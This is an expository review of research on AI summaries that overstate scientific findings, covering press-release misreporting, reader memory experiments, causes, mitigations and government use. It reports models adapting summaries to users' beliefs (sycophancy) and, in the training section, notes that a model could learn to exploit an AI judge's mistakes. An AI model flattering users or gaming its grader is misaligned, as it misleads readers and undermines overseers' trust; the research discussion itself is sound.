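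Suppose 30% of the human summaries generalized. Their odds of generalizing would be 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08 for the AI summaries, or 2.08/3.08, which is about 68%. The AI summaries would be 2.25 times as likely to generalize, not five times. The table repeats the calculation for other invented starting percentages.

| Human summaries that generalize | AI summaries that generalize | Ratio of shares |
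|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 68% | 2.25 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

If more than about 21% of human summaries generalized, an AI share 4.85 times as high would exceed 100%, which is impossible. These conversions are approximate because the published odds ratio is adjusted for differences between articles.

Sumner and colleagues avoided this confusion by reporting the shares as well as the odds. 81% of news stories made an exaggerated causal claim when the press release had one, compared with 18% when it didn't. The first share is 4.5 times the second, although the odds are 20 times as high.

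Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, repeats the phrase "nearly five times as likely" but leaves out the odds ratio, so its readers can't spot the problem. *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, a summary on Scimex, a site for journalists, makes a stronger claim. It says of the 4,900 AI summaries of abstracts analysed that "they were five times more likely to overgeneralise findings than human experts".

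The comparison with experts used only the 600 summaries of full medical articles, which three models wrote. Scimex adds that the prompts requested "systematic, detailed and faithful" summaries, but the models in this comparison received a version of the plain request. The news release on the same page is worded more carefully and attributes the result to "some chatbots".

Utrecht's release similarly widened the scope of another number. Peters and Chin-Yee report in their abstract that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The release opens by saying that chatbots' summaries reach "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, without mentioning that the range covers three of the ten models.

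The 73% figure comes only from LLaMA 3.3, when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. With a plain request for a summary, most models' rates were less than half that. "Up to" keeps the sentence true, but a reader who also sees the headline could easily think that most chatbots get most summaries wrong. The word "inaccurate" also adds a new claim, because the researchers measured whether a conclusion was broader than the source's, not whether it was false.

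The headline's "most" has some support, since Peters and Chin-Yee counted six of the ten models as overgeneralizing. The release also recommends Claude near the end, so someone who reads that far will learn that the models differed. But "nearly five times" was already in the paper's abstract, so even a faithful summary of it, by a person or a model, would have repeated the phrase.

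## Do readers notice, and does it change what they believe?

A mistake in an AI summary can change what readers remember and how they reason, even when they know an AI wrote the summary. In experiments, general warnings about AI did little to prevent this, but looking for errors and going back to the original helped. Most of these experiments planted a false detail in an account of an event, so they are only indirect evidence about readers of a scientific summary that omits a caveat.

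### The same sentence, read by experts and laypeople

The psychologists and biomedical researchers in Peters and colleagues' study read research conclusions more narrowly than laypeople did. Each person read the 18 conclusions, six worded as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge, and rated how widely each one applied and how credible it was. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows by how many points each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's on five-point scales.

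| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A half-point gap would result if half of one group moved up one option on the scale. Most of these differences are therefore modest, but ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generics a full point higher than laypeople did.

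The gap between experts and laypeople is a problem for anyone who relies on an expert to check an AI summary. One conclusion in the study was that CT screening "reduces mortality from lung cancer". A lung specialist might approve that sentence while thinking of the heavy smokers in screening trials, but a healthy nonsmoker might take it as a reason to get a scan.

Whether the specialist would object depends on why experts read such sentences narrowly. They may silently add limits that everyone in their field knows, and so see nothing wrong, or they may be more alert to claims that go too far and might ask for a change. Peters and colleagues favor the second explanation because experts in the two fields distinguished generics from past-tense conclusions more sharply than laypeople did. If the experts had been adding the limits themselves, the wording should have mattered less to them.

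The published gaps may not describe generics alone. They are almost identical to the gaps the paper reports for all three wordings combined, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the gap between psychologists and laypeople was half a point wider for past-tense conclusions than for generics. If the figures in the table are averages over the three wordings, psychologists rated generics only about 0.1 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.4 points narrower.

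On either reading, experts and laypeople differed most on past-tense sentences, by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points. An expert who changes "reduces" to "reduced" may think the sentence now covers only the people in the trial, but laypeople still read such sentences broadly. Peters and colleagues therefore doubt that advising authors to use the past tense will reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. The difference also makes tense a weaker guide to how the public will understand a summary than Peters and Chin-Yee assume in their scoring.

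The participants saw single sentences without context, and a full summary might have corrected some of their impressions. The question also doesn't distinguish how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader thinks the finding applies.

### Does caution cost credibility?

Writers sometimes avoid qualifying a claim for fear that readers will trust it less. In this study, past-tense conclusions were slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points on average across people and models, and hedged conclusions were less credible than generics, by 0.14 points. Both effects are small, and the first suggests that writers can use the past tense instead of a generic without losing trust. Readers were also slightly less inclined to read more about a finding, share it or use it when the wording was cautious.

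The result for hedges combines conclusions that used "might", which were a third of the total, with conclusions that began with "the study suggests that". The participants' comments indicate that they disliked "might" much more. One wrote about a conclusion with "might": "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

Peters and colleagues also asked which of four sentences would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. The percentages for people exclude those who did not choose one.

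| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |

ChatGPT-5 most often chose the generic, the wording people liked least, and often justified it as confident, direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's, even though it rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 did. The wording a model chooses is therefore a poor guide to how broadly it will interpret someone else's wording.

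### Readers can't reliably spot AI writing

Readers who know that AI summaries tend to overstate findings can read them more carefully only if they can recognize them. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with expertise in machine learning evaluated abstracts from their own field. Some were the researchers' originals, some were AI-edited versions of those, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had written the rest from the full papers.

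About half of the participants had to guess how the abstracts had been written. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, compared with about 33 expected from random guessing, and were moderately confident in their answers. They labeled only 10 abstracts as entirely AI-written, although 33 were. One participant credited an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". Another thought the complicated phrases in a human-written abstract had probably come from a language model.

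Of the other participants, who were told how each abstract had been written, 55% preferred the AI-edited version when they saw all three side by side. Among those who had to guess, no version was significantly more popular. So the overall preference for edited abstracts seems to depend partly on knowing that a person and a model had both worked on them.

The researchers conclude that disclosure itself increases trust, but their data support this only for abstracts with a human author. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the original abstracts was 0.38 among participants who had to guess the source and 0.78 among those who knew it. For edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For purely AI-written abstracts, they were 0.51 and 0.54.

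The ratings measure how trustworthy the abstracts seemed, not whether they matched the papers. Someone can trust an accurate summary without knowing who wrote it, so failing to recognize AI writing is not a mistake in itself. But readers who rely on style to decide which texts to check may check the wrong ones. For instance, some participants treated missing figures as a sign of AI when the researchers themselves had left them out.

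### How a false detail changes memory

The clearest evidence that a faulty AI summary can affect readers comes from a study that used summaries of animations rather than of scientific findings. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people one of two short animations of a car hitting a pedestrian. The two were almost identical, but the car approached a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that either matched the animation they had seen or named the wrong sign, then answered questions about the original animation.

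Of the 328 people in the analysis, those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference, nor did their familiarity with AI or their trust in it.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 96.6% of people correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video, so they hadn't simply forgotten it. The question about the sign offered two choices, so 44.8% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants probably kept their own memory while others adopted the summary's version. The accurate summary would also have reminded people of the right sign, so the 39-point gap includes its help as well as the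 inaccurate summary's harm.

The misleading summaries were AI-written texts that the researchers had edited to include the wrong sign. Sim and colleagues also tested what models get wrong on their own. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. This kind of omission is more like a lost caveat than a swapped road sign is, but the memory experiment did not test it.

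Most people who read a summary of a scientific paper have never read the paper, so they have no memory of it to distort. The closest case is an adviser who read a report last week and refreshes their memory with an AI summary before a meeting. If the summary gives the wrong patient group, the adviser may tell everyone else that they read it in the report.

Another experiment used written articles, which are nearer to that case. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, with the AI either honest or deliberately misleading. Participants later had to say whether particular points had appeared in the original. Deccan Herald reports that people given misleading summaries or chats remembered less of the true information and were less confident in what they did remember.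 A false claim in a summary may therefore weaken a reader's memory of the accurate parts too.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about publicly debated issues, with or without an AI summary, and found that the summaries influenced people's opinions. By contrast, in the experiment on causal wording, reading one abstract barely changed people's beliefs. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the AI summary, the search page or the topics explain the different results.

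### Warnings do less than checking

Many AI products display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested such a disclaimer in one of two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, and the disclaimer made no difference. A stronger warning, which tried to lower trust in AI before people read the article, made them trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the false claims afterward worked better.

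Readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong. Even if they have become more skeptical of AI, they may still accept a false claim that sounds as plausible as the true ones around it.

Readers may also not realize that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with product reviews, people said they trusted users' reviews more than AI summaries. Yet the AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they said it was the stronger influence. Making such readers more skeptical might achieve little, because they already think they are discounting the AI.

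Giving readers something to do has worked better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed their view of it. Monitoring the report for errors reduced these effects, as did watching an officer's body-camera footage. The researchers call these safeguards "largely effective" in their journal abstract, but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial.

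Readers of a scientific summary would do the equivalent by looking for overstatements and opening the paper. Opening the paper should carry over better, because the participants who monitored the police report had read an accurate account the day before and could compare the two. A reader who has only the summary can notice that a sentence sounds too strong, but not that a trial excluded people over 65. A link to the source would help only readers who followed it and knew what to look for.

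Readers who know the field seem to fill in some of what is missing, but in Peters and colleagues' study, only psychologists and biomedical researchers clearly read the conclusions more narrowly than laypeople did. The 20 scientists from other fields also seemed to read them more narrowly, though that difference could be due to chance. An overseer with a doctorate in another subject may therefore be only slightly less likely than a layperson to read a conclusion too broadly. In the experiment on causal wording, even an explicit note about a study's design had no clear effect on the causal claims educated readers wrote in their own summaries.

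### Illusions of understanding

A summary can also leave people believing they understand a subject better than they do. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this concern prominent in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). They start from the fact that everyone relies on what other people know. When an explanation is always available, people can easily mistake access to it for their own understanding.

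Messeri and Crockett describe three ways in which scientists who rely on AI could go wrong:

- In an *illusion of explanatory depth*, they believe that they understand something more deeply than they do.
- In an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, they believe that they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- In an *illusion of objectivity*, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

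They worry that science could produce more while understanding less, especially if many researchers use the same tools and ask the same kinds of questions. Their paper is an argument about where AI could lead science, not an experiment. The first illusion applies most directly to readers of summaries.

In experiments on explanatory depth published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Someone who reads that a drug "is effective" might similarly feel informed until a colleague asks for whom, at what dose and compared with what.

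Showing that AI summaries cause this illusion requires evidence that readers understand less and that they don't realize it. There is good evidence that they understand less, at least when compared with people who do their own searching. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health, using either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. The chatbot users learned faster but had shallower knowledge afterward. When they wrote advice, they included fewer concrete facts, and their advice was more alike. That similarity fits Messeri and Crockett's worry about everyone relying on the same tools.

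The evidence that readers overrate their understanding is weaker. In the studies of plain-language summaries by Guo, Sohn and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, readers' ratings of the texts were a poor guide to how much they understood. But readers can find a text clear and still know they have only a rough idea of the subject. They also sometimes notice that something is missing, as readers of the relayed version of the library article partly did.

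## Why do models do this, and what reduces it?

Researchers don't know why language models distort findings. The most likely causes are training that rewards confident answers and habits that models pick up from human writing, but the main studies of AI summaries did not separate their effects. Instructions reduce distortion more when they name what to preserve, such as the degree of certainty, though many errors remain. A second model can catch many of those errors, but it also flags some accurate statements.

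### Does a model strengthen claims it believes?

Models might strengthen claims that match what they learned in training. For example, a model that learned that exercise lowers blood pressure might change a paper's "may lower" to "lowers". Belem and colleagues tested this explanation on the scientific findings from their rewriting experiment. They measured whether models supported or opposed each claim and how strongly, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it should have been clearly positive if the explanation were right.

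In an earlier experiment, models interpreted words like "possibly" as expressing more certainty when they judged the statement to be true. This judgment may therefore affect how models interpret hedges more than how they rewrite them.

Familiar phrasing could still contribute. A model trained on many papers about a topic may reuse their usual wording, regardless of how it would answer a direct question about the claim. Belem and colleagues suggest this as one reason models changed the certainty of scientific findings more often than the certainty of X-ray sentences, which describe patients the models have no prior information about. They did not test this explanation, and the prompts for the two kinds of text also differed.

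### Habits from human writing

Models learn from text in which people already overstate results. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies that found overly broad conclusions in scientific papers across many disciplines, and suggest that models learn to overgeneralize from such text, just as they learn gender or political bias. But they did not examine any training data, or test whether a model trained on more careful writing would overgeneralize less.

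Training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one study, different models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts, and the share of summaries with generalized conclusions ranged from 19% to 89% depending on the model. Developers probably train on much of the same public text, so later stages of training likely matter too.

The evidence that the requested genre matters is better, because researchers can change only the request. The models Belem and colleagues tested changed how certain a finding sounded more often in news sentences than in paraphrases. News requests still increased certainty more often after the researchers accounted for model, length and similarity to the source. Claude and Gemini often used stock phrases from science journalism, such as "Researchers have".

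Genre can't explain everything either. The models changed certainty more often than journalists did, and they also changed it in plain paraphrases.

### Ratings that reward confidence

After a model has learned from text, developers usually have people compare its answers, then train it to produce the kind they prefer. If these people prefer answers that sound certain and apply widely, the model may learn to drop hedges and limits.

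The best evidence that training on human ratings makes models sound more certain comes from a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, which Belem and colleagues describe. It compared how models at different stages of training answered questions. Models favored words that strengthen certainty after training on human ratings, and the raters had penalized expressions of uncertainty. But those models were answering questions, not rewriting a source text. A direct test would give the same rewriting task to one model before and after this stage of training.

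Peters and Chin-Yee offer a weaker argument when they suggest that finished products overgeneralize more because developers have tuned them more heavily to be helpful. Their evidence is that ChatGPT-4.5, still a "research preview" at the time, overgeneralized less than ChatGPT-4o. But the two models differed in many other ways, and a preview can already have had a lot of training on human ratings. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that new training may have overwritten older skills (catastrophic forgetting), but they have no direct evidence of it.

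Okumura's experiment with managers is consistent with the idea that training for helpfulness reduces caution. But he stresses that words such as "suppression" describe the models' outputs, not what happens inside them.

### Missing text and the user's views

A model that reads only the abstract will repeat the abstract's overstatements, but this doesn't explain the overstatements that the model adds. Models overgeneralized even when Peters and Chin-Yee gave them full articles, and in Isch and colleagues' study of causal wording, full texts and abstracts led to similar summaries.

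Thelwall raises a different possibility, that a model judges certainty partly by topic. GPT-OSS 120B rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. It may have been responding to the wording, since hedges were less common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal. We can't tell from Thelwall's data whether it relied on wording or topic, but if it relied on topic, it could make a tentative result in electronics sound firmer than an equally tentative one in sociology.

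Models may also adapt a summary to what the user already thinks, a tendency called *sycophancy*. The University of Pennsylvania lab that ran the study of causal wording reports that summaries can shift with the user's attitudes and beliefs, but it gives no figures.

Related experiments that did not use summaries had conflicting results on how much it matters whose opinion the model is given. In *BASIL* (2025), models shifted toward a belief when the user held it, but much less when a third party did. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often moved toward a stated answer whether or not it was the user's own. When a source described as reliable contradicted the user, the models favored the source's answer more often.

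That last result is encouraging because a model writing a summary has the source in its context. But a user who says "I've heard this drug works" doesn't clearly contradict a paper that says it "may" work, so a model could drop the hedge and seem to agree with both. A model can also copy every number from a failed trial correctly and still make the result sound promising, so *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of AI statistical analysis, separates factual changes from changes of tone.

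### Why instructions gave opposite results

The three main studies all tried to make models more careful by changing the prompt, and the table compares their results. The first row combines results for the six models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with both prompts on medical abstracts. The last row describes Isch and colleagues' follow-up and relies on Silicon Canals' account, which doesn't give the rate for a plain request.

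| Instruction | What the researchers counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce no inaccuracies | Summaries with generalized conclusions | 53% | 64% |
| Preserve meaning and certainty, don't hallucinate | News rewrites with changed certainty | 64% | 42% |
| The same | Paraphrases with changed certainty | 51% | 40% |
| Be cautious | Summaries with causal claims | – | 5% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of summaries with such conclusions rose by a smaller factor. The effect varied a lot between models. The next table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had generalized conclusions. The "step by step" prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps.

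| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy increased the number of generalized summaries by 71 in total, and DeepSeek accounted for 41 of them, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The effect of each prompt varied by model, so a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

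Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction backfired, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant can make them think of one. They call this speculative, and Belem and colleagues' results count against a general rule that prohibitions backfire. Adding another prohibition, "Do not hallucinate", to their prompts did not make models sound more certain in paraphrases.

A simpler explanation is that "inaccuracies" is too vague. Changing "was effective" to "is effective" is not obviously inaccurate, so the instruction doesn't clearly tell the model to keep the past tense. Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. The first two, to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, reduced the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text", which names the problem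 directly, lowered it to 19.4%.

The scoring may also explain part of the conflict. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed past tense to present in 47 of 200 summaries, up from 41 with the plain request, but it introduced generic wording in 47, down from 51. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the tense in 33 summaries, up from 23, and introduced generic wording equally often with both prompts. For these two models, the apparent backfire came mostly from tense changes, which are a weak sign that a reader will misunderstand the finding.

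Even with the best instructions, the AI judge found changed certainty in about 40% of Belem and colleagues' rewrites, though some of these were probably false alarms. The requests also worked against the instructions, because the models had to avoid copying the source's phrases in one task and sound like *The New York Times* in the other.

By subtraction, about 21% of the paraphrases still sounded less certain than the source, so the instruction mainly evened out the errors instead of preventing them.

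Asking a model to be cautious has a similar risk. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that adding a qualification can correct an overstatement but can also introduce doubt that isn't in the source. If a randomized trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, a summary saying that the drug "may be associated with" lower blood pressure would pass a check for causal overstatement and still misreport the trial.

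The Annenberg School for Communication reports that, with some prompts, summaries contained fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts they were based on. Those summaries may be scientifically sounder, but they are less faithful to their sources.

These results suggest that users should ask the model to keep specific features of the original, such as the patient group, the time period, the past tense and each "may". Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers add a hidden instruction to use the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction would almost certainly improve a model's score on their measure, but it might help the public less, because laypeople in a later study by Peters and colleagues still interpreted past-tense conclusions broadly.

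### Why setting the temperature to zero gave opposite results

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses words. Suppose a model is continuing the phrase "The drug" and gives "reduces" a probability of 50%, "may reduce" 30% and "reduced" 20%. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option with those probabilities. At 0.7, the probabilities become about 57%, 28% and 15%. At 0, the model always picks "reduces".

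In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half of the summaries had generalized conclusions at 0.7, about 19% would have them at 0. But Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion in every model, by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

Both results could be correct. Temperature 0 makes a model stick to its most probable wording, which helps only if that wording is faithful. In the example above, it would remove the hedge every time.

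The way each study counted errors could also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as generalized if even one statement of results was too broad. Suppose a model usually keeps the past tense but slips 10% of the time. A summary with five such statements would then have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one slip, and temperature 0 would remove them all. Belem and colleagues tested single sentences, which give stray errors fewer chances to add up. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in the models they used and the settings they compared with temperature 0.

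Temperature is therefore not a dependable remedy. Most people can't use it anyway, because many chatbots don't let them change the setting.

### A second model as checker

A second model could also compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty. Belem and colleagues propose this but did not try it as a remedy, though their tests of possible AI judges give some idea of how well it would work. The table shows how many of 100 pairs of each kind the judge said had changed in certainty in the right direction. The last column instead counts pairs it said had changed in either direction.

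| Checker | Weakened claims caught | Strengthened claims caught | Equal claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 80 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning first | 99 | 91 | 13 |

When the model explained its reasoning first, it caught more changes but raised three times as many false alarms. At that rate, a summary with ten faithful claims would get about one false alarm, and a system that rewrote every flagged sentence could introduce new errors. The small model flagged claims less readily but missed nearly half of the weakened ones.

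The judge has to see both texts at once, because scoring each one separately misses small differences. Even then, real rewrites are harder to judge than these deliberate edits. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge gave conflicting answers for 7% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the rewrite. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to settle these cases, but it failed on about a third of them because its answers also changed with the order.

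People struggle with borderline cases too. Three of the researchers labeled 150 of the test pairs by hand and agreed well on which claims had become stronger or weaker (a kappa of about 0.74), but not on which had stayed the same (0.22). A checker is therefore most useful for catching clear changes.

### Matching claims to evidence

A checker has to match each claim to the part of the source it comes from. Belem and colleagues' judge did this for whole abstracts and X-ray reports. In a small test on 160 pairs of X-ray sentences, its verdicts were generally in the intended direction, but it still lacks independent human validation.

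Linking to the source is easier but does less to prevent changes in meaning, because a link helps only if someone compares the claim with the cited passage. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

Strict editing rules can prevent many errors, but not all. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models suitably hedged paragraphs and the data behind them, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Without further rules, all 45 revisions added unsupported material or overstated the findings. GPT-4o-mini added 54 superlatives and removed hedges from every paragraph.

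The researchers then added rules to keep the revisions within the evidence. The models still removed hedges, in 29 and 11 instances, even where they added no new number or comparison. A system that checks only figures and words like "outperforms" would miss these changes. The test was preliminary and used invented paragraphs, and asking for a "compelling" text tends to encourage exaggeration. The results are still a realistic warning for researchers who use AI to polish their papers.

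A template with fixed fields for details such as the patient group, side effects and limits would also make omissions easier to spot. ChatGPT-4o succeeded with a prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, which gives this idea some indirect support.

However, a template protects only the details its designers think to include. For example, the trial records in Williams's study had no separate field for side effects.

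### Training against distortion

Developers could also train models to preserve certainty. In one common method, a model writes several versions of a text, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-than-average versions more likely. To apply this to certainty, the score could be 1 minus the size of the change, as in this invented example:

| Rewrite of "The drug may help" | Change in certainty | Score | Score minus average |
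|---|---|---|---|
| The drug might help | 0 | 1.0 | +0.27 |
| The drug probably helps | +0.2 | 0.8 | +0.07 |
| The drug helps | +0.6 | 0.4 | −0.33 |

Training would discourage "The drug helps" and favor "might help". It would also slightly encourage "probably helps", which overstates the source but scores above the group's average. If an AI judge supplies the scores, the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

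*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to a related problem, getting models to express their own uncertainty. The researchers estimated a model's real confidence from how consistently it answered the same question, then rewarded it for reporting a matching confidence score. They gave extra weight to good answers when the model also accurately predicted how well its scores would match. This improved results by up to 63% over standard training of the same type. Another model then turned the scores into suitable hedges, and human evaluators preferred the wording to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average.

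For summaries, the method needs to train a model to match the paper's confidence. A model trained to express its own confidence might write "the drug helps" because its confidence is high, even though the paper says "may". Most users and organizations also can't train a model, because that requires access to it and a lot of computing power.

### Review by the original authors

Researchers are well placed to notice mistakes in summaries of their own studies. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' test caught errors that an outsider could easily have missed.

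But authors are not neutral judges of how strongly to state their results. Many of the abstracts in Isch and colleagues' collection made causal claims that the data could not support, and an author who made such a claim might approve a summary that repeats it. Authors may also read a broad sentence more narrowly than the public will. A better review might pair an author with someone from the intended audience, who would say what they took the summary to mean.

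Authors don't have time to check every AI summary of their work, especially when a chatbot writes a new one for each user. Checking is more practical for a single summary that many people will read, such as a press release or an official briefing. When a journal publishes a paper, it could also ask the authors to approve a short list of limitations, which AI tools could then copy word for word.

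## What follows for policymakers and overseers who rely on AI explanations?

Officials can reasonably use AI to sort and summarize more text than they have time to read. But before they approve something risky, they or someone they trust should check the few facts the decision depends on. Governments have mostly tested how well AI sorts public comments and how much time it saves. Those tests don't show whether decision-makers learn the limits of a technical finding when AI explains it to them.

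### How governments use AI summaries

More than 5,000 UK officials used a government tool called Redbox to summarize documents and draft briefings, according to THINK Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The government has since stopped developing Redbox, but it still uses another tool from the same program, Consult, which sorts the public's responses to policy proposals into themes. In May 2025 the government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them.

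The OECD was more cautious. According to its *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), staff used AI to help summarize consultation responses, but people still read and checked every one.

Local planners have a similar tool, PlanAI, which Greater Cambridge's planning service developed with the University of Liverpool. In an initial trial, it cut the time needed to analyze consultation responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to the UK housing ministry's post *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026). Five other planning authorities then began testing it. MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that their officers were reviewing the summaries to make sure they properly captured the responses. The time saved doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, but it gives officers time to check them. An officer who saves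 18 hours and spends three of them comparing the summary with the responses still saves 15 hours.

### What official evaluations found

The best-known government trial of AI summaries is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024, Amazon ran the test for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator. According to ASIC's account, quoted by interest.co.nz, the model Llama 2 70B and ASIC staff both summarized five public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% and the AI summaries 47%.

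ASIC's assessors generally agreed that the AI summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check the facts or because the original presented the information better. They also said that one of the model's most significant problems was its limited ability to pick up nuance and context (quoted in Riotact, 2024).

News coverage turned this into a much broader finding. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces a Crikey news story that opened by saying AI "is worse than humans in every way at summarising documents". The trial had tested one model on five documents from one inquiry. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that ASIC expected later models to do better. The public learned of the results only because a Senate committee asked for them. David Shoebridge, the senator who requested the report,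 said agencies should publish such trials routinely.

The UK's 2025 evaluation of Consult was more favorable. It compared the themes that Consult and human reviewers assigned to each response in a live Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers agreed with and the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If Consult and the reviewers each assigned 100 labels and had 76 in common, the score would be 0.76.

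The differences had a negligible effect on which themes ranked highest, and the median review took only 23 seconds. But a ranking can stay the same even when an important point is lost. Suppose that, of 1,000 responses to a consultation, 600 mention cost, 300 mention staff training, and five describe the same serious injury, which the proposed rules wouldn't prevent. If a tool misses all five, cost still ranks first and training second. The omission hardly matters to someone measuring public opinion, but a safety regulator would miss the most useful responses.

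When the UK's science department used Consult on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report.

No government appears to have published a comparable test of whether AI briefings preserve the scope, certainty and caveats of technical evidence. An agency could run one cheaply by taking 50 past briefings, having AI write new versions from the same sources, and asking specialists which differences could have changed the decision.

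### Depending on experts one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) asked how people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He answered that you can have good reason to believe a claim if your evidence about an expert gives you good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for it.

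Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. Nobody could have done the experiment alone. He concluded that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. So an official isn't wrong to rely on advisers.

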